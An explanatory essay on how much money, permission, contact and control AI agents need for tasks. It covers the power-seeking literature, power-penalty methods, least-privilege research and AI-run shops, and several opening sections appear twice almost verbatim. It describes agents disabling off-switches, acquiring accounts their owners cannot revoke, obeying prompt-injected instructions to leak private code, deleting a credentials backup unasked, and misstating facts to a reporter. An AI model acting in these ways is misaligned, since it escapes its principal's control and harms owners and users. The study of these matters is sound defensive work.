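# What money, permissions, contacts and control ambitious AI tasks require

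## Why does it matter how much power a task gives an AI?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a web browser, a payment card or a code repository. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, such as a shopkeeper who asks it to keep the shelves stocked or a hospital that lets it run the appointment book. Some tasks require very little, such as summarising a contract, for which an agent needs only the contract. Others require the agent to spend money, log in to accounts, get replies from strangers or change how a system runs. A principal who delegates such a task also gives the agent some power, and it is often unclear how much of that power the task needs.

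### Four resources and four acts

A task can require four main kinds of power. Money includes the funds an agent can spend and the commitments it can make, such as taking on credit or promising to pay. Permissions are rights of access, such as a login to the stock system or the right to change a company's code. Contacts are the people and firms who will answer the agent, and the reputation that makes them answer. Control is the ability to decide how something runs from day to day, such as a warehouse, a server or a team. An agent can use each kind to gain the others. For example, an agent with no budget but with permission to send invoices from the firm's address can bring in money, and an agent with money can usually buy access.

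Saying that an AI "handles the purchasing" doesn't specify which powers it has, because different parties can do different parts of a purchase. Someone decides what to buy and at what price. Someone fills in the order and releases the payment. Someone holds the money and later the goods, either by title (legal ownership) or by custody (the practical ability to move an asset elsewhere). Someone can revoke, meaning cancel the order, freeze the card or end the buyer's access. A department store's buyer, for example, chooses the stock for a whole season without access to the store's bank account, and the store can dismiss the buyer and keep the stock.

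For software, custody matters more than title. Legal systems do not generally treat a program as an owner, so title to whatever an agent acquires will sit with some person or company. But a program that has the password to an account can empty it, whoever the owner is. Revoking also takes time, and the time varies a good deal. A bank can freeze a card in minutes; nobody can unsign a contract. The same division into acts carries over from money to the other resources:

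| | Deciding | Carrying out | Holding | Revoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Choosing which records to change | Making the change through a login | Possessing the password or key itself | Cancelling the login or replacing the key |
| Contacts | Choosing whom to approach and what to offer | Writing and sending the messages | Having the mailbox, number and name that people reply to | Closing the mailbox and telling people who now speaks for the firm |
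| Control | Setting tomorrow's delivery routes | Sending the routes to the drivers | Being the only party able to operate the routing system | Going back to manual routing or bringing in another operator |

Retained power is what the AI would still hold or influence after the principal ended the task. It can be small even when the AI uses a lot of power during the task. An agent might move millions between a company's own accounts all day and retain nothing once the company closes its login. An agent that spends only fifty dollars might retain a great deal if it has the only copy of a password, or if suppliers have got used to trusting what it says. It also retains power if staff keep asking it what to do after its job has formally ended. Security engineers already limit access in advance, under the rule of least privilege, and estimate how much an intruder could destroy before anyone noticed.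 Considering retained power extends these checks to the period after the job is over.

### The argument that agents will seek power

Writers on AI safety worried about power long before AI systems could make purchases. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will show certain tendencies, including acquiring resources, unless their designers counteract them. The standard illustration is a chess-playing robot. If more resources lead to better chess, the robot has a reason to get them, even though nobody designed it to want wealth. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) extends the same reasoning to committees, companies and bacteria.

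The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some means make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this idea instrumental convergence. In 2014 he concluded that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating machine superintelligence.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power mathematically as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It proves that in many environments where someone can switch an agent off, most goals make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. The result applies to optimal behavior in a simplified model, and the paper leaves extending it to trained systems for future work.

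Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses this idea in an argument with six premises: by 2070, (1) powerful agentic systems will be feasible; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people; (5) the problem will grow until humanity as a whole is powerless; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe.

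*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that an agent may not pursue power even when power would be useful, since it may have other goals that it won't give up to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that does pursue power may seek only a modest amount, as most people do when they ask for a salary, but the argument for catastrophe needs agents that would go as far as disempowering humanity.

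Thorstad also doubts that errors in training will produce goals as extreme as that. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A chat answer is thin evidence of what an agent would do over a thousand steps with real tools. But the distinction between power being useful to an AI and the AI pursuing it doesn't depend on this evidence, and it seems correct to me.

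## Why does it matter how much power a task gives an AI?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a web browser, a payment card or a code repository. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, such as a shopkeeper who asks it to keep the shelves full or a hospital that lets it run the appointment book. Some tasks require very little. To summarise a contract, for example, an agent needs only the contract. Other tasks are impossible unless the agent can spend money, log in to something, get a reply from a stranger or change how a system runs. Delegating such a task gives the agent some power, and it is often unclear how much of that power the task needs.

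### Four resources and four acts

The power a task requires comes in four main kinds. Money includes the funds the agent can spend and the commitments it can make, such as credit or a promise to pay. Permissions are rights of access, such as a login to the stock system or the right to change a company's code. Contacts are the people and firms who will answer the agent, and the reputation that makes them answer. Control is the ability to decide how something runs from day to day, such as a warehouse, a server or a team of people. An agent can use each kind to gain the others. For example, an agent with no budget but with permission to send invoices from the firm's address can bring in money, and an agent with money can usually buy access.

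An AI that "handles the purchasing" could have one or more of four powers, which different parties can hold separately. The first is deciding what to buy and at what price. The second is carrying out that decision by filling in the order and releasing the payment. The third is holding the money and later the goods, either by title (legal ownership) or by custody (the practical ability to move an asset elsewhere). The fourth is revoking, which includes canceling the order, freezing the card or ending the buyer's access. A department store's buyer, for example, chooses the stock for a whole season without access to the store's bank account, and the store keeps the stock if it dismisses the buyer.

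For software, custody matters more than title. Legal systems do not generally treat a program as an owner, so title to whatever an agent acquires will sit with some person or company. But a program that has the password to an account can empty it, whoever the owner is. Revoking also takes time, and the time varies a good deal. A bank can freeze a card in minutes; nobody can unsign a contract. The same division into acts carries over from money to the other resources:

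| | Deciding | Carrying out | Holding | Revoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Choosing which records to change | Making the change through a login | Possessing the password or key itself | Cancelling the login or replacing the key |
| Contacts | Choosing whom to approach and what to offer | Writing and sending the messages | Having the mailbox, number and name that people reply to | Closing the mailbox and telling people who now speaks for the firm |
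| Control | Setting tomorrow's delivery routes | Sending the routes to the drivers | Being the only party able to operate the routing system | Going back to manual routing or bringing in another operator |

Retained power is what the AI would still hold or influence after the principal ended the task. It can be small even when the AI uses a lot of power during the task. An agent might move millions between a company's own accounts all day and retain nothing once the company closes its login. Another agent might spend fifty dollars and retain a great deal, because it has the only copy of a password or because suppliers are used to taking its word. An agent also retains power over the work if staff keep asking it what to do after its job has formally ended. Security engineers already limit access in advance under the rule of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job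 requires. But a program can follow that rule throughout a job and still end up with something its principal cannot take back.

### The argument that agents will seek power

Writers on AI safety worried about AI systems gaining power long before those systems had payment cards. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. For example, a chess-playing robot has a reason to get more resources if they would help it play better, even though nobody designed it to want them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, extended this reasoning to committees, companies and bacteria.

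The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea instrumental convergence. He argued that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom's 2014 conclusion that existential catastrophe is "the default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence.

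Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalized the idea mathematically, defining power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They proved that in many environments where someone can switch the agent off, most goals make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. Their result applies to optimal behavior in a simplified model, and they left the question of whether it extends to trained systems for future work.

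In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses the idea in an argument with six premises. The first three are that by 2070 powerful agentic systems will be feasible, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that systems with the goals people intended will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The other three are that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, that the problem will grow until all of humanity has lost its power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

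In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the argument for AI catastrophe does not show that an agent will seek power just because power is useful to it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent may likewise have several goals and refuse to sacrifice all the others to one. Even an agent that does pursue power may pursue only a modest amount, as most people do when they ask for a salary, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs agents that would go as far as disempowering humanity.

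Thorstad also doubts that errors in training will produce goals that extreme. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine itself a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a chat answer is a poor guide to what an agent would do over a thousand steps with real tools. Even without it, though, defenders of the argument still have to show that an AI would pursue power, not only that power would be useful to it.

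Gallow used decision theory to ask which choices rationality favours when an agent's desires are picked at random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve the agent's present desires, or that leave more choices open later, but none towards the other means on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources. It is debatable how reassuring this is, because money and access are valuable largely for the choices they leave open.

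A more sympathetic paper, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), defends the idea that power is a convergent goal but argues that the idea has limited predictive value. It predicts an agent's behavior more reliably when the agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If that is right, the amount of power within an agent's reach matters as well as its goals. An agent that can place orders of up to $200 with one wholesaler is far from having such a chance, and its principal can keep its power that limited.

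Caution also makes sense even with an agent that has no inclination to gather power, because it can misread an instruction, and an intruder can trick it or take it over. In each case, the damage depends on what the agent can access.

### Putting a price on the agent's own power

If agents may gather power as a means to other things, a designer could try to penalize them for gaining it. One possible measure of power is empowerment, a concept from information theory that describes roughly how far an agent's actions can determine what happens next. A person locked in a room has much less of it than the same person with a car and a phone. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues considered having an agent keep its own empowerment low, on the intuition that greater control tends to bring larger side effects. However, the measure depends on how one describes the available actions, so two descriptions of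 the same agent can give different values.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, raised that objection and proposed a different measure, attainable utility preservation. The attainable utility of a goal is how well the agent could do at that goal if it tried. Alongside the real task, the designer supplies a set of other goals, which the agent never pursues and which serve only for measurement. For each possible action, the agent estimates how well it could do at every one of these other goals after taking the action, and how well it could do after waiting for one step instead. The differences add up to the penalty:

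*score = reward for the task − λ × (total change in attainable utility ÷ total attainable utility after waiting)*

The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the penalty gets. The penalty was originally meant to protect against badly specified goals. A factory robot with the wrong instructions might break expensive equipment, and correcting its instructions afterwards would not undo the damage. A robot that keeps its ability to do many other things roughly constant will probably still be able to do the right thing once someone tells it what that is.

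The penalty counts gains in an agent's ability to pursue a goal as much as losses, even when the goal is the right one. An agent that hides from the people coming to switch it off ends up more able to pursue every goal than if it had waited, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested the idea in five small grid worlds, where the agent could move in four directions or wait. In one, a crate blocked the way and a careless push would wedge it in a corner permanently; in another, the agent could disable its own off-switch. Five randomly generated goals were enough to produce careful behaviour, although none of them involved crates. The simplest version of the agent still disabled the off-switch, because its penalty compared each action with waiting one step. If a measuring goal pays one point for every step the agent stays on, with future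 points discounted at the rate used in the experiments, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on its next move. The penalty therefore counts a change of 1 point, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would count 250. The proposed remedy is to look several steps ahead. The same problem arises when an agent gains power gradually, because each step changes little compared with a brief wait.

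Turner later summarized this line of work in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and claimed that the method scales to complex environments. Even in those environments, however, the penalty measures only the power an action adds. Power that the principal has already given the agent is on both sides of the comparison, so it isn't penalized. If a shopkeeper gives the agent an unlimited card on the first morning, the penalty will not put a limit on the card.

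### Restocking a shelf in two ways

An AI agent that manages the tea stock in a small shop needs to have forty boxes on the shelf by Thursday. It could order them through the owner's wholesale account, using a login that the owner has capped at a monthly limit. Or it could open its own account, with a login, payment method and credit line that only the agent controls. The shop gets the same boxes at the same price either way.

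This illustration uses three measuring goals, with invented values between 0 and 1 for how well the agent could achieve each. The restocked shelf is worth 1.

| | Agent waits | Orders on the owner's account | Opens its own account and orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy different stock for the shop | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.7 |
| Send goods to another address | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Obtain goods after dismissal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
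| Total change | 0 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Change ÷ 0.8 (the total after waiting) | 0 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Score if λ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.375 |
| Score if λ = 1 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.25 |

The column for the owner's account changes slightly because the order uses up a little of the month's limit. With the lighter penalty, the agent still does better by opening its own account than by leaving the shelf empty, but clearly worse than by ordering on the owner's account. With the heavier penalty, the agent would rather leave the shelf empty than open an account.

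In both versions the agent decides what to buy and places the order, but the versions differ in who holds the account and who can revoke it. If the account is the owner's, she can delete the agent's login when she dismisses it, and the agent keeps nothing. If the account is in the agent's own name, a dismissed agent still has the account and its credit line. The sales representative also still has the agent's address and no particular reason to call the owner.

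The penalty will discourage this only if the designer measures the right things. If the designer had listed only the goal of buying different stock, the scores at λ = 0.5 would be 0.96 and 0.8, a small gap. The agent might also get a second program to open the account. Its own measured abilities could then stay almost the same, even though the account was out of the owner's reach.

Some researchers therefore measure people's power rather than the AI's. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes having an AI increase people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends this to whole populations, aggregating power fairly across people and over time. In the shop, such a measure would fall if the agent's account became the only way to get tea, because the owner would have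 one fewer option. Using the measure requires modeling what the owner knows and how she is likely to behave, which is harder than listing what a login can do.

All of this assumes that the owner has an account. Suppose she has none, and the wholesaler sells only to buyers who sign up and build their own payment record. With λ at 1, the agent waits, because waiting scores 0 and the only possible order scores −0.25. With λ at 0.5, it fills the shelf, but it then has the account and everything that goes with it. The general objection to penalties on power is similar: if valuable tasks require an AI to gain power, an AI that avoids gaining power is useless for them. A cruder version of this problem appeared in the small-world tests. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and, with it, the agent's ability to do anything else.

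The objection holds only where the task itself requires the AI to have the power. The shop just needs some account to exist. The owner could open one in her own name, build the payment record herself and give the agent a login, and the heavy penalty would then be no obstacle. But she would have to sign up, pay the bills and notice when an order looks wrong. For a task that runs through the night with several hundred suppliers, that could easily be more trouble for her than the agent's work is worth.

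## How can one tell which powers a task needs?

The simplest way to find out whether a task needs a power is to take that power away from the agent, keep everything else the same, and run the task again. The task may fail, take longer, cost more, or run as before. This withholding test works for money, contacts and control as well as logins.

Suppose the agent that orders tea for the shop has a login to the wholesaler's site, a saved payment card and full access to the owner's email. Without the login, it cannot place an order. Without the card, it can still fill the basket, but the tea arrives a day late because the owner pays when she next looks at her phone. Without the email access, nothing changes. So the login is necessary, the card is convenient, and the email access is not needed. The agent has that access only because the owner connected her whole account on the first day and never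 narrowed it.

These answers hold for one task at a time. If the owner asks the agent to chase a late delivery, it may need the email after all. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally for agent skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. An action is unnecessary for a request if the agent still carries out the core steps and meets the user's goal without it, even if the output differs. One skill in the study logs the user's work sessions and charts them, but its instructions also have the agent send the chart to an outside Telegram account and collect the user's command history. Both of these actions are unnecessary when the user asks for last week's chart.

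Wu and colleagues also count an action as excessive if the request does not authorise it, even when it helps. The withholding test cannot show whether an action is authorised. If an agent can finish a report only by reading a colleague's private files, the access counts as necessary under the test, even though the person who asked for the report may have had no right to grant it.

### Running the test on software agents

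Programming suits the test because a finished program either passes its checks or doesn't. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to rule files, which contain instructions for coding agents working on a project and which an attacker can use to plant other instructions. A language model lists the permissions a file calls for, and the system then removes one at a time and reruns the same job from the same starting point. In the paper's example, the job is to rename a function, but the rule file also contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside machine. The renamed function still passes every check when the connection to that machine is blocked, so the system flags the file. In the evaluation, the system flagged all 314 attack files and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of 22 cents per file.

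The test works only if the definition of success comes from somewhere other than the file under inspection. Otherwise, an attacker could use the file to make the upload part of that definition. Removing a permission must also reduce what the agent can do. Withdrawing permission to read one file has no effect if the agent may still read the whole folder.

Testing one power at a time also fails when an agent has two logins that can each place an order. The task still works when either one is removed, so the test marks both as unnecessary, but the agent needs at least one of them. The tester has to remove one login for good before testing the other, so the order of removal decides which login the agent keeps. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), the smallest sufficient set of permissions is not unique for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface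 to Microsoft's office services, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's equivalent. The competing sets always allow different operations. Official privilege ratings are little help in choosing between them, since Microsoft's scale puts a permission that reaches 355 operations on the same level as one that reaches 11, so someone has to judge which set could do more harm in the wrong hands.

A failed run is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the agent may have missed another way to do the job. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 89 command-line tasks to twelve coding agents, first with full freedom and then under a strict company-style policy. The policy limited network connections to an approved list, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about these limits, so they encountered them as ordinary errors.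 The researchers found that the standard solution still worked under the policy for 50 tasks, and they wrote a compliant alternative for another 32. The remaining 7 required something the policy forbade.

All twelve agents nevertheless did worse, with success rates falling by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and costs rising by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success and the largest rise in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell 18 points with little extra cost. The 7 impossible tasks can account for at most 7.9 points of any agent's drop, so an agent that lost 18 points also failed at tasks that had a permitted solution. Each agent tried each task only three times under each policy, so the ranking of agents is rough.

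In another test in the same experiment, the agents lost only their administrator rights. Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6%, and adding the other limits lowered it only slightly more, to 53.9%. Such a drop often shows only that this particular agent needs administrator rights for the work, and a better agent, or the same one with a hint about the permitted route, could do it without them.

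### From permissions for a role to permissions for a task

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formalised the rule of least privilege for computer programs in 1975. Organisations never applied it to people task by task, because working out fresh permissions for everything a clerk does in a day was impractical. They gave access by role instead, so everyone in the accounts department got whatever anyone there might need. Later schemes tried to limit access by price or by time. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed that intelligence staff spend tokens to open documents, with more tokens needed for riskier access. Companies now also lend administrator rights for a fixed period.

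Much access still goes unused. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting site. In their own example, a coding assistant with a common type of GitHub token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs only two read-only tools. Excess permissions were less common among agent skills, where Wu and colleagues confirmed them in 6,590 of 68,312, or about one in ten.

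Access that a task doesn't need can do harm even without an attacker. In a test from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were junk. Three also deleted a backup of login credentials. The agents could delete anything in the folder and had to guess what the user meant.

Agents make it easier to work out permissions in advance, because their tasks arrive as text that a program can read before the agent starts. Noyan (2026) tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments and fifteen possible permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. He trained a small language model on 500 tasks to predict which permissions a task needs, and tested it on the other 100. The baseline gave every agent all fifteen permissions.

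| What sets the permissions | Risk-weighted access removed | Tasks denied something they needed |
|---|---|---|
| The department's role | 27.9% | 2% |
| The model that reads the task | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both together | 84.4% | 23% |

Choosing permissions by reading the task removed about three times as much access as choosing them by role, but it also left more than a fifth of the tasks without a permission they needed. The middle column makes the method look better than it is, because it counts wrongly removed permissions as successes. An agent with no permissions would score 100% on that measure. Noyan had required in advance that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a needed permission and that the average precision of the grants reach 0.90, but no setting met both conditions. A larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly denied access on only 11% of tasks but gave unneeded access on 42%,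 compared with 23% for the small model. The experiment compared lists of permissions, and no agent carried out the tasks.

Noyan also tried fixed bans on dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a customer database while being able to send requests to outside websites. The bans added nothing while the trained model was working. With the model switched off, they reduced the access of three departments by 11.5–13.6% and blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The data department lost the most, 28 of its 90 tasks. All 28 needed the web and none needed the uploaded files that the ban was meant to protect, but the department's role included both permissions, so the ban removed web access in advance. A ban that applied only when an agent tried to use the second permission would have allowed 56 of the 57 tasks blocked across the company. Noyan has not yet tested that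 version on a working agent.

Wu and colleagues had the same difficulty with skills. When they deleted every action they had found excessive, agents could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks, because an action that is excessive for one request may be essential for another. When they instead kept the actions but allowed each one only if the request called for it, agents completed all 249 tasks, and the number of excessive actions fell by 88.56%.

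### Agents that ask for less

Permissions fixed at the start also fail when a task changes along the way, for example when an agent reading a program finds that it has to repair it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose that an agent start with a small set of permissions and request more as needed, within bounds the owner has set. Each added permission is temporary, and while it lasts it uses up a budget that refills slowly. Permission to write uses three times as much of the budget as permission to read. Budget use also rises as the agent comes closer to combining three things: text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a channel through which it can send data out or change things. Having one of the three multiplies budget use by 1.5, and having two multiplies it by 3. The scheme never allows all three together, and it still counts sensitive data the agent has read after the agent gives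 up access to it.

In the worked example, an agent that handles public bug reports has to repair a program. Reading the code uses 1.5 units of its budget a minute, and reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12. The agent reads first, borrows the right to write for six minutes, then returns it, using 93 units in total. Borrowing both rights for twenty minutes from the start would have used 240. When a planted instruction later tells the agent to collect private code and publish it, the agent gets access to eight private projects for 11 to 18 minutes each before the budget runs out, and the three-way ban stops it from publishing anything. These results come from a short simulation whose numbers were chosen to show how the scheme behaves, so they are not evidence that it works. The scheme would also block some legitimate work. A user who wants to move private code into a public project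 would need an exception, and a hijacked agent could use up the whole budget and leave none for legitimate tasks.

The scheme is meant to get agents to choose cheaper permissions by showing them the prices. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of situations in which a weaker tool is enough for the job, and found that agents commonly picked a stronger one, more so after the weaker tool had failed temporarily. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, then ran all 544 situations on eight models and added each tool's privilege level to its description. With these labels, the models chose needlessly powerful tools less often, by up to 19.3 percentage points, whereas irrelevant details in the same format had no such effect. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed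 the move to a stronger tool until the ordinary ones had failed. Labels combined with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of situations that an agent completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

A model can also be trained to use only the authority a task needs. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks that involved running commands and calling tools. They scored how much authority was enough for each task on six scales, such as changing data, reading secrets and reaching outside systems. The model lost reward for exceeding that level, even when the environment blocked the attempt. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that finished the job safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and excess-authority events fell from 4.56%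 to 0.79%.

Little of this carried over to unfamiliar tests. On ToolPrivBench the trained model chose needlessly powerful tools in 45.0% of situations and the untrained one in 45.2%. An explicit instruction to prefer lower privilege lowered the rates to 37.9% and 41.2%. After 400 more training tasks, half of them in the style of the benchmark, the trained model's rate without the instruction fell to 38.05%, so the method can teach the missing behaviour once somebody has identified it. The headline figures also come from the best of three training runs; the other two reached about 86% on a smaller test where the best reached 97.63%. Tu and Tu recommend using the training in addition to permission gates and sandboxes, because a model's learned restraint is not guaranteed to hold in new situations.

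### Power that a list of permissions does not show

A reviewer who checks each agent's permissions separately can still miss power. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes gatekeeping, in which an agent has no access to something but can approve access for others. An agent that decides who may open the payroll file may have no right to open it, so its own permissions look harmless even though it can give anyone access. The withholding test would not reveal the problem either. If the agent loses the right to approve access, requests pile up and the job fails, so the test correctly shows that the job needs this power but not how much power it gives the agent.

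Agents can also combine their access. Suppose one agent reads customer records and writes summaries to a shared folder, while another reads the folder and can email people outside the company. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. To find such cases, Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can message each other. He keeps the arrows that link sufficiently distant or sensitive parts of the organisation, then treats each agent as able to do everything that it and the agents further along the arrows can do. The method also flags an agent that can influence its own approver, for example by writing the evidence the approver relies on.

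Parisel's theory is supported by a constructed example but no field data, and it tends to overstate the danger. An arrow shows that one agent could influence another, not that it could control what the other does. But a single agent can combine permissions without another agent's help. In one reported attack, which Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa use as their running example, a malicious instruction in a public GitHub project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. The agent already had permission to read the private projects and write to the public one.

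### Putting a figure on exposure

Knowing that a task needs a power leaves open how much the principal stands to lose if the agent misuses it. For money, a simple formula gives the exposure:

*exposure = limit per day × days until someone notices and revokes the power + commitments that nobody can undo*

Suppose a business has $100,000 in its account and takes three days to notice that its purchasing agent has gone wrong and block it. If the agent has a card with a limit of $500 a day, the business could lose up to $500 × 3 = $1,500. If the agent has access to the whole account, the business could lose all $100,000, because the agent could move everything on the first morning.

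| What the agent has | Days until revoked | Commitments that cannot be undone | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card limited to $500 a day | 3 | None | $1,500 |
| The same card, with a check every evening | 1 | None | $500 |
| The same card, and the right to sign orders | 3 | $4,000 non-refundable order | $5,500 |
| The whole account | 3 | None | $100,000 |

The tea is restocked in every row, so by the withholding test, access to the whole account would be a convenience at most. By the formula, that convenience adds $98,500 of exposure. An evening check takes some of the owner's time, and a mandate to buy one named item below a set price would reduce the exposure further.

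The number of days is the least certain part. An agent that empties an account attracts attention quickly, but one that orders slightly too much every day might go unnoticed for a month. Thirty days at $500 come to $15,000. The count should also include the time a cancellation takes to work, because some systems keep accepting a cancelled credential until they receive the update, and requests already under way still go through.

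For other powers, the daily limit might be a number of records or messages, but some losses happen all at once. An agent can disclose a customer list in seconds, and nobody can take it back, so the whole list should be counted among the irreversible commitments. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore keep such powers outside their budget scheme and either forbid them or require approval for each use.

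The agent must also be unable to change the limit. If the purchasing agent can approve a higher limit on its own card, or influence another agent that approves limits, the $500 limit protects very little and the business could again lose up to $100,000.

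## What must an AI hold to run a small business?

The tea shop in the earlier examples is invented, but AI agents have also run real shops. Several of these shops belong to Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. It began in 2025 with a snack fridge in the office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and in 2026 it opened a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. An AI made most of the daily decisions in all three, while people and companies remained responsible for contracts, staff and debts.

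### Three shops run by AI agents

In the first experiment, called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent manage a shop made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and decided what to stock and what to charge. According to Anthropic, it could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers, change prices at the checkout, and email wholesalers or people who would restock the fridge. But the email tool could not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

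After the shop lost money, Anthropic changed the set-up. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on newer models and had software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory list showing what each item had cost, a browser for comparing suppliers, and a tool for creating payment links so that it could collect money before ordering. Anthropic deliberately withheld a payment interface, so Claudius had to check with a person before every purchase. It also gave Claudius two AI colleagues, a "CEO" named Seymour Cash and a merchandise designer named Clothius.

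The gift shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. The Observer reports that Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which was also built on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate card and told it to run a retail business. The café opened the same month under Mona, an agent that ran on Google's Gemini. Its budget was a little over $21,000, according to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*.

The division of powers is clearest at Andon Market. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes Andon Market as a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs owns. Luna, the store's AI, cannot be a party to a contract, so whichever of these companies holds the card and the account is presumably responsible for ordinary orders.

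| | Who decided | Who paid | Who was legally responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Luna, though Andon Labs approved significant purchases | Andon Labs, through the $100,000 budget | The company that holds the card |
| Stock | Luna chose it; human staff unpacked and shelved it | The same budget | The company that owns the shop |
| Pricing | Luna | The shop, whenever a price was too low | The company, as seller |
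| Supplier terms | Luna | The same budget | The company, as buyer |
| Staff | Luna chose them and set their pay; people reviewed and carried out a dismissal | Andon Labs, which guaranteed their pay | Andon Labs, as employer |
| Lease | Andon Labs | Andon Labs, at $7,500 a month | Andon Labs, as tenant |
| Bank account | Luna could use it | Andon Labs put in the money | The company, as account holder |

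### Buying and stock

Claudius was good at finding things to buy, and it never needed the power to pay for them. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. In the second phase, a person checked every purchase, and money-losing weeks largely disappeared even as the business expanded to New York and London. By the withholding test, an AI can run a shop of this size without being able to release payments. It is unclear how much the check itself contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and its employees gradually got tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic also doesn't report how much time people spent on the purchases.

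Luna has more freedom, although accounts differ on how much. In *On Running a Real Business*, posted about two weeks after the opening, Luna claimed to have ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and arranged art consignments without prior approval. Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases. Both accounts can be true if the routine orders are small. The post isn't strong evidence, since Luna also told NBC News why it had chosen a particular brand of tea for the shop, then emailed minutes later to admit that the shop doesn't sell tea.

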